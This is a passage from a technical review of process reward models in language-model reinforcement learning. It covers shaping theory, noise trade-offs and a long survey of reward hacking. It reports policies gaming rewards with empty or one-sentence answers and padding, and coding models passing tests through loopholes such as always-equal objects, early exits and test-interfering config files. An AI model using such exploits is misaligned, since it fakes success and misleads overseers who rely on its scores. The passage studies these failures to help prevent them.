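They prove that this converges if |η| + γ|1 + η| is below 1, which means η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The potential settles at η/(1 + η) times the optimal value of the unshaped task. (The theorem as printed omits the η in the numerator, but the proof includes it.) With η = 0.1 and γ = 0.8, the potential of a state whose two actions are worth 0.8 and 0.4 converges to about 0.07. Both actions lose that amount, so the gap between them stays at 0.4. This proves convergence for a potential that depends on the learner, which the 2012 theorem doesn't do.

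However, the permitted range is narrow: at γ = 0.99, η must stay below about 0.005. On 40 Atari games with that discount, η near 2, about 400 times the limit, gave the best overall results. The median score rose from about 45% to 60% of human level. With the best non-zero η for each game, 21 games improved by more than 10% and six got worse. These counts probably overstate the benefit, because the researchers chose among six values of η using the same five runs per game that they report.

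Their analysis suggests why such large values can work. For a simpler method that learns only state values, they prove that this shaping is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the task reward by the same factor. With η = 2, the learner takes steps three times as large towards values a third of the size, which can be stable if the original learning rate was small. In the convergence proof, by contrast, each update replaces every Q-value completely. The equivalence is only a rough guide to the Atari learner, which uses Q-values and a neural network.

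It also means some of the benefit may come from a better learning rate rather than from shaping itself. The potential contains only what the learner has already estimated, whereas a PRM can add information from other data.

DQN keeps a slowly updated copy of its network to stabilise training. The researchers expected this copy to make a better potential, but the rapidly changing main network worked much better. So a potential that changes at every update does not necessarily destabilise a deep-learning system. We can infer less from this result about a lagging critic, because here the potential and the value estimate come from the same network and change together.

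### Restoring the cancellation and its cost in noise

Each error has a remedy, and most of the remedies add little noise.

| Source of error | Setting that removes it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging critic | λ = 1 | More noise from the rest of the answer |
| Lagging critic, with λ below 1 | Subtract the PRM's latest change from the critic's output | Scoring each text with both versions of the PRM |
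| Average subtracted from every step | Add up the rewards first, then subtract the average | Little or none |
| Credit for the immediate step only | Use the full reward-to-go | More noise from later steps |
| PRM fitted to the batch it scores | Score before fitting | Scores are one update old |
| Clipping | One policy update per batch | Less learning from each batch |
| Mismatched discounts | Use the same γ in the shaping reward and the return | None |

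The two-branch example shows how λ = 1 can make updates noisier. If the policy picks A and B equally often and the critic is perfect, the average update to the log-odds of A is 0.1 for any λ. The variance of a single answer's update is 0.050 at λ = 1, 0.045 at λ = 0.95 and zero at λ = 0. Going from 0.95 to 1 adds little variance here because the answer has only two steps. In a long answer, λ = 0.95 multiplies the noise from a token 100 places later by 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, while λ = 1 keeps all of it.

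A developer can offset the extra noise by sampling more answers, since the variance of the average is inversely proportional to their number. An accurate PRM also reduces the noise. The PPO runs by Cui and colleagues gained from PRIME's token rewards at λ = 1 despite the noise, but without a run at a smaller λ, we can't tell how much, if at all, using λ = 1 reduced accuracy.

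## Fourth dispute: whether retraining removes exploits faster than the policy finds them

Many training systems leave a learned score in the return, as PRIME does with the PRM's score for the finished answer. The theorems don't cover that score, and the policy gets extra return from any answer the PRM overrates. The damage depends on how fast the policy shifts towards such answers and how fast retraining lowers their scores.

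### Exploits of frozen PRMs

A frozen PRM never lowers a score, so training against one shows what happens without correction. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) used a method called AgentPRM to train an agent on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. Both the agent and the PRM are 3-billion-parameter language models. To train the PRM, he collected 10,000 runs and labelled each action with the average result of the runs that took it in the same situation. The agent then learned from the PRM's scores alone, with no outcome reward. After 400 steps, its success rate began to fall from 82% towards 70%, while the PRM's scores on validation tasks kept rising.

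Choudhury names two possible causes: the agent drifts away from the behaviour in the PRM's training data, or the PRM has seen too few runs. To study the second, he trained PRMs on 10,000 and 70,000 runs. The falling curve comes from the PRM trained on the smaller set, so it alone doesn't show how much the extra data helps. He also trained several PRMs on different parts of the data to see whether disagreement among them could warn of exploitation, but all their scores rose together.

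Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme failure in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, again with a PRM's score as the only reward, and tried two published PRMs. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B estimates the chance of success, and they used its score for the last step as the reward. That reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, but accuracy never exceeded 3 or 4%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B locates the first mistake, so they used the lowest score of any step. That reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write only one sentence, saying that it would solve the problem step by step, which gave the PRM no mistake to find.

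To find out what the Skywork PRM was rewarding, the researchers reworded the trained policy's answers to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy scored 0.246, so 43% of the gain from training came from style. The rest of the gain survived the rewording, but this doesn't show that the policy reasoned correctly, since its accuracy on the training problems was low.

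These problems were far too hard for such a small model, so training had very few correct answers to reinforce. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how easily the scores inflate than of how a PRM would affect a capable policy.

Tiwari and colleagues also searched directly for strings of 100 tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions. The strings raised the Skywork PRM's average score from 0.24 to 0.95 but lowered the Qwen PRM's from 0.66 to 0.44. A developer who relied on this test would have chosen the Qwen PRM, which then failed completely in training. The search only added text to existing solutions, while the policy could leave the solution out.

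A policy can also exploit a process reward model by padding its answers. By the end of the PRM-only run in *PAPO*, all three sampled answers to a hard number theory problem drifted into the same unrelated exercise about perpendicular vectors.

### Same data, different labels, different exploits

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained a PRM without human labels or known answers. It learns to place the first mistake in a solution where a language model's probabilities make a mistake most plausible. For comparison, they trained a supervised PRM from the same base model on the same solutions, with human labels. They used each PRM in PURE, which takes roughly the lowest step score as the return. The table shows when reward hacking began in runs with no outcome reward.

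| Policy | Supervised PRM | Unsupervised PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Around iteration 30 | Around iteration 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Before iteration 50 | Not within 532 iterations |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | After several hundred iterations | Not within 532 iterations |

The exploits differed too. With the supervised PRM, the policies ended up writing empty or nearly empty answers, which scored about 0.65. With the unsupervised PRM, Qwen2.5-7B wrote one correct opening step and stopped, which typically scored above 0.9. To find out why, the researchers trained a third PRM in the usual supervised way, but on labels from the unsupervised one. The policy still hacked it, but by writing the whole solution as a single long step instead of giving empty answers, so the type of exploit seems to come mainly from the labels rather than the training procedure.

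Nobody would have predicted this from an ordinary accuracy test. When Gadetsky and colleagues used the two PRMs to pick the best of eight answers, average accuracy was 60.0% with the supervised PRM and 60.1% with the unsupervised one.

They also ran versions with a verifier's reward on a tenth of the data. This did not reliably delay hacking, which began earlier in one run of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the supervised PRM. Cheng and colleagues, who developed PURE, had found that the same proportion kept training stable.

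### A toy race

An example with invented numbers shows how retraining can stop an exploit and how long that takes. Suppose the PRM's score is the only reward. The exploit is a type of answer whose probability of success is 0.3 lower than that of ordinary answers, but the PRM overrates it by 0.5. The PRM scores ordinary answers accurately, so the exploit scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 higher than they do, and the policy moves towards it.

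At the start, 5% of answers use the exploit. In each round, the policy generates a batch of answers, the PRM scores them, and the policy's log-odds of using the exploit change by 5 times the net gain. The developer then retrains the PRM on the same batch. If 5% of the answers in the batch used the exploit, retraining shrinks the overrating by the same percentage.

The log-odds start at ln(0.05/0.95) = −2.94. The first update adds 5 × 0.2 = 1, which raises them to −1.94, a share of 13%. Retraining meanwhile reduces the overrating from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475, so the next net gain is 0.175.

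| Round | Overrating | Net gain | Exploit's share, retrained PRM | Exploit's share, frozen PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.20 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.48 | +0.18 | 13% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.42 | +0.12 | 26% | 28% |
| 4 | 0.31 | +0.01 | 38% | 51% |
| 5 | 0.19 | −0.11 | 39% | 74% |
| 6 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 27% | 89% |
| 7 | 0.09 | −0.21 | 13% | 95.5% |

With a frozen PRM, the exploit appears in more than 95% of the answers after six updates, whereas with retraining it peaks at 39% and then declines. But retraining barely helps in the first three rounds, because the PRM learns about the exploit only from answers that use it. The exploit has to become common before its score falls below that of honest answers.

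Starting with a rarer exploit has little effect on this result. If the initial share is 0.1%, the exploit peaks after eight updates instead of four, but it still reaches 35%. A faster policy has a larger effect. If the log-odds move by 10 times the net gain, the exploit peaks at 77%.

Developers have some control over that speed. *SimHack* (2026) finds, from 325 reinforcement-learning runs on programming problems, that when reward hacking starts depends on the training recipe, chance, and how inclined the model was to hack at first. Sampling more answers per prompt made hacking start earlier, and ordering problems from easy to hard made it worse. Choudhury's method slows the policy by penalizing it for moving away from the previous policy, whose runs supplied the PRM's training data.

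An outcome reward reduces an exploit's net gain more directly. If an accurate verifier's reward counts in full on every answer, the exploit loses another 0.3, and its net gain falls from +0.2 to −0.1. The policy then uses it less from the start, even with a frozen PRM. If the verifier covers only a tenth of the problems, the average loss is 0.03 and the net gain is still 0.17, which may be why the added verifier did so little for Gadetsky and colleagues. Even with full coverage, an exploit overrated by more than 0.6 would still have a positive net gain. The video-editing agents in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* had an outcome reward, yet they apparently used up their interaction budget on habits the process reward favoured, such as inspecting and reflecting.

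The model leaves out generalisation. A real PRM might learn to reject an exploit from a handful of examples, but it might also lower the scores of honest answers that resemble the exploit.

### Retraining in practice

Choudhury retrained the PRM and then the policy in three iterations. The agent's success rate on unfamiliar games rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then to 85.8% and 88.1%. Within each iteration, the success rate levelled off as the policy began to exploit the current PRM, and a new PRM allowed further progress. Later policies had also trained for longer, so this is not a controlled comparison. But success fell when training continued with the same PRM, so extra steps alone probably don't explain the gains.

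*Cooper* (2025) directly compares frozen and updated reward models, though not PRMs specifically. With a frozen reward model, accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, just as the training reward jumped to nearly 1. With a reward model updated alongside the policy, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.05%. PRIME's comparison of retrained and frozen PRMs also supports retraining.

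Correcting the reward model doesn't necessarily repair a policy that has already exploited it. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers repeatedly retrain a reward model on new preference judgments. Policies tended to exploit the reward model less with each iteration, although performance gains also shrank. Restarting from the base policy each time was robust, but policies initialised in other ways often failed to recover from early exploitation.

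### Errors that retraining can correct

The toy model assumes that every answer using the exploit yields an accurate training label for the PRM. This holds if the policy writes such answers and the verifier judges them correctly. The empty answers that Gadetsky and colleagues found would meet both conditions. A verifier rejects an answer with no result in it, so a PRM retrained on those verdicts should soon give empty answers low scores.

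Retraining on the policy's own answers corrects overrating more readily than underrating. When the PRM overrates a kind of answer, the policy produces more of it, which provides more data for correcting the score. Underrated answers become rarer, so a good method could disappear from the batches before the PRM has been trained on enough examples to raise its score.

Overrating is also the more common mistake in several published PRMs. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM approved 95% of correct steps but also 69% of incorrect ones. They blame this partly on the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of whole solutions are.

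They also show why such mistakes are costly when a system samples many answers and picks one that the PRM approves. Let p be the share of right answers and α the chance that the PRM approves a wrong one. If it approves every right answer, then with enough samples the chance of picking a right answer approaches

p / [p + (1 − p)α].

With p = 0.2 and α = 0.3, this is 0.2/0.44, or about 45%, however many answers the system samples. If the PRM instead rejects some right answers but never approves a wrong one, the chance still approaches 100%, but more slowly. With a fixed policy and a fixed PRM, selection can't exceed the 45% ceiling. Retraining can raise it by lowering α on the wrong answers the policy currently writes, provided the labels are correct.

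### Errors in the labels

If the verifier accepts an exploit, retraining teaches the PRM to accept it too. Suppose 0.35 of the toy model's 0.50 overrating comes from the verifier's mistakes. Retraining can then remove only the other 0.15. The exploit's net gain never falls below 0.05, so its log-odds rise by at least 0.25 in every round, and the policy eventually chooses it almost every time.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how far a policy can exploit a faulty verifier when there is no PRM. The researchers trained models with GRPO for 20 rounds, with 320 sampled answers in total. The verifier's average acceptance rate rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs changed in the same direction. A PRM trained on these verdicts would have learned to score almost every answer as correct. Wrong answers already made up 56% of those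 the verifier accepted from the starting model, so the experiment shows how hacking spreads but not how it first appears.

Potential-based shaping would not have helped here, because the policy that is best according to a faulty verifier can include the exploit.

In such cases, a frozen model can be the safer choice. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests this on simulated tasks without language models. An agent using a reward model frozen after pretraining matched the ideal reference agent on five of seven tasks, but its performance collapsed where the reward model contained errors. A reward model that keeps learning may already have learned to reward the hack by the time the agent's behaviour changes. A developer therefore has to judge whether errors are more likely in the existing model, which retraining can correct, or in later labels,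 which a frozen model never learns from.

Labels from a language model carry that model's errors. In the unsupervised PRM, for example, the training score could become misleadingly high if every solution in a batch received the same label, regardless of where the mistakes were, and the researchers had to correct for this. Retraining such a PRM on the policy's newest answers would keep the data current, but the same language model would still supply the labels. If that model overrates an answer with one correct step and no result, more examples won't correct the error.

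The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* favours retraining but warns that the evaluator and the policy may converge on a new, less visible form of hacking. This seems most likely when the evaluator's labels come partly from the policy, because there is then no outside check on the two.

### New exploits after a correction

A correction can also remove one exploit and leave the policy free to find others. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tested this on a reward model trained on preferences. The researchers listed the behaviours that a policy had exploited and paired each preferred response with a response that showed at least one of these behaviours. They trained a new reward model on these pairs and repeated policy training. Scores on MindEval, their separate measure of quality, again rose and then fell while the reward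 kept rising. Most of the exploits in the second run differed from those in the first.

The reward model was corrected once and then frozen again, so continual retraining might still have kept up with the policy. But the result rules out the idea that the reward model had only a few faults and that the first run had exposed them all.

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026), repeated correction did no better. The researchers let models exploit loopholes in simulated systems of rules and added patches over 100 iterations in five environments. The best scores levelled off early, but the number of loopholes found kept growing. Many patches blocked the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism, so later answers followed the patch's wording and still used the loophole. These patches were written constraints, which generalise differently from a neural network's updates,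 but a PRM that learned to reject only the phrasing of an exploit would have the same weakness.

### What happens when the evaluator changes

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied what happened to exploits when the reward changed partway through training. (The paper's abbreviation, PRIME, is unrelated to the training method of that name.) They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on competition problems. The reward was the fraction of tests passed in an incomplete test suite with three loopholes. The model could return an object that counts as equal to anything, end the program early, or add a configuration file that interferes with the tests. A complete test suite measured real success but did not affect the reward.

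An answer counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete suite and below 0.1 on the complete one. The share of hacks reached a sustained 25% around step 164. At about step 180, when 40% of answers were hacks, the researchers copied the model and continued training under several different rewards, without telling the model about the change.

Three of the copies each had two loopholes closed and one left open. After 60 more steps, the hacking rate was 61%, 54% or 49%, depending on which loophole remained, and 85 to 91% of the hacks used that loophole. Closing two loopholes shifted the hacking to the remaining one without reducing it.

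Another copy continued training on the complete test suite. Hacking fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, and the rate of honest solutions recovered to nearly half. After 80 steps, the researchers restored the original reward. Hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, whereas it took 164 steps to reach that level in the original training.

Throughout the period on the complete suite, the model could still explain the exploits. The researchers gave it a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each solved the task, whether the tests would accept it and why. It consistently gave strong answers on all three points for about 73% of the hacks. Better rewards had made the model hack less often without changing what it knew about hacking. This retained knowledge isn't needed to explain all of the quick return to hacking, because a model that still hacks 3% of the time has a head start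 over one that has yet to discover any exploit.

As with a retrained PRM, the reward changes while the policy is learning, and the policy has to adapt. But here the researchers closed known loopholes by hand, completely and at once, and deliberately left another one open. Retraining changes a PRM gradually, affects the scores of many answers together, and may close loopholes that nobody has identified. The finding that hacking shifts to exploits that still earn reward probably carries over, since it only requires that some overrated answers remain. The figures of 22 and 164 steps are specific to this model and these tests.

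The rapid return matters for PRMs because later training can undo a correction. In the toy model, the exploit becomes rare again once its score has fallen, so later batches contain few examples of it. A PRM trained only on recent answers may gradually start to overrate the exploit again, and the policy would then return to it in fewer steps than it took the first time. Keeping examples of old exploits in the PRM's training data is an easy precaution.

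### How often to retrain

Most experiments compare a retrained PRM with a frozen one without varying the retraining interval. The intervals differ widely between systems. PRIME updates its PRM once per batch and *RL Tango* once every three policy updates, while Choudhury trained the policy for about 400 steps before replacing the PRM. These systems also differ in tasks, models and rewards, so their results don't show which interval is best. Wu and colleagues compared their method with a version that makes more policy updates between reward-model updates. But they treated that version as an alternative to importance weighting, a correction in their reward-model training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the interval.

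The toy model suggests that delay matters even when the amount of data stays the same. Suppose the developer retrains after every third round, using all the answers written since the last retraining. The exploit's share then reaches 51% before the first retraining, instead of peaking at 39%. That retraining lowers the exploit's overrating to just under 0.3, so the share stays close to 51% for the next three rounds and drops only after the second retraining.

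Retraining more often has drawbacks that the toy model leaves out. Each update uses fewer answers, so the PRM may overfit to them, and a critic has less time to adjust to the new scores. The best interval probably depends on how fast the policy is changing, so a fixed schedule is unlikely to be ideal.

A developer with a reliable verifier could instead retrain whenever the PRM's average score exceeds the actual success rate by some margin. This signal comes late because an exploit hardly moves the average while few answers use it. In the toy model, the average excess in the first round is only 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. A developer who waited for an excess of 0.1 would first retrain in round 3, when the exploit already accounted for 28% of answers. Beigi and colleagues found an earlier sign in their main run, where the model's ability to explain the exploits crossed a threshold about 40 steps before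 sustained hacking began. However, they chose that threshold after seeing the data and tested it only on known loopholes.

Stopping the retraining also carries a risk. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested whether reward functions that researchers had corrected during training could be used, unchanged, to train new policies. In simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response, the new policies came close to the best possible performance. But in glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when a policy trained for many more steps than the correction had covered. Wu and colleagues' frozen PRM also worked for a fresh copy of the base model, but neither result supports freezing a PRM and then training the policy for much longer than the PRM's training covered.
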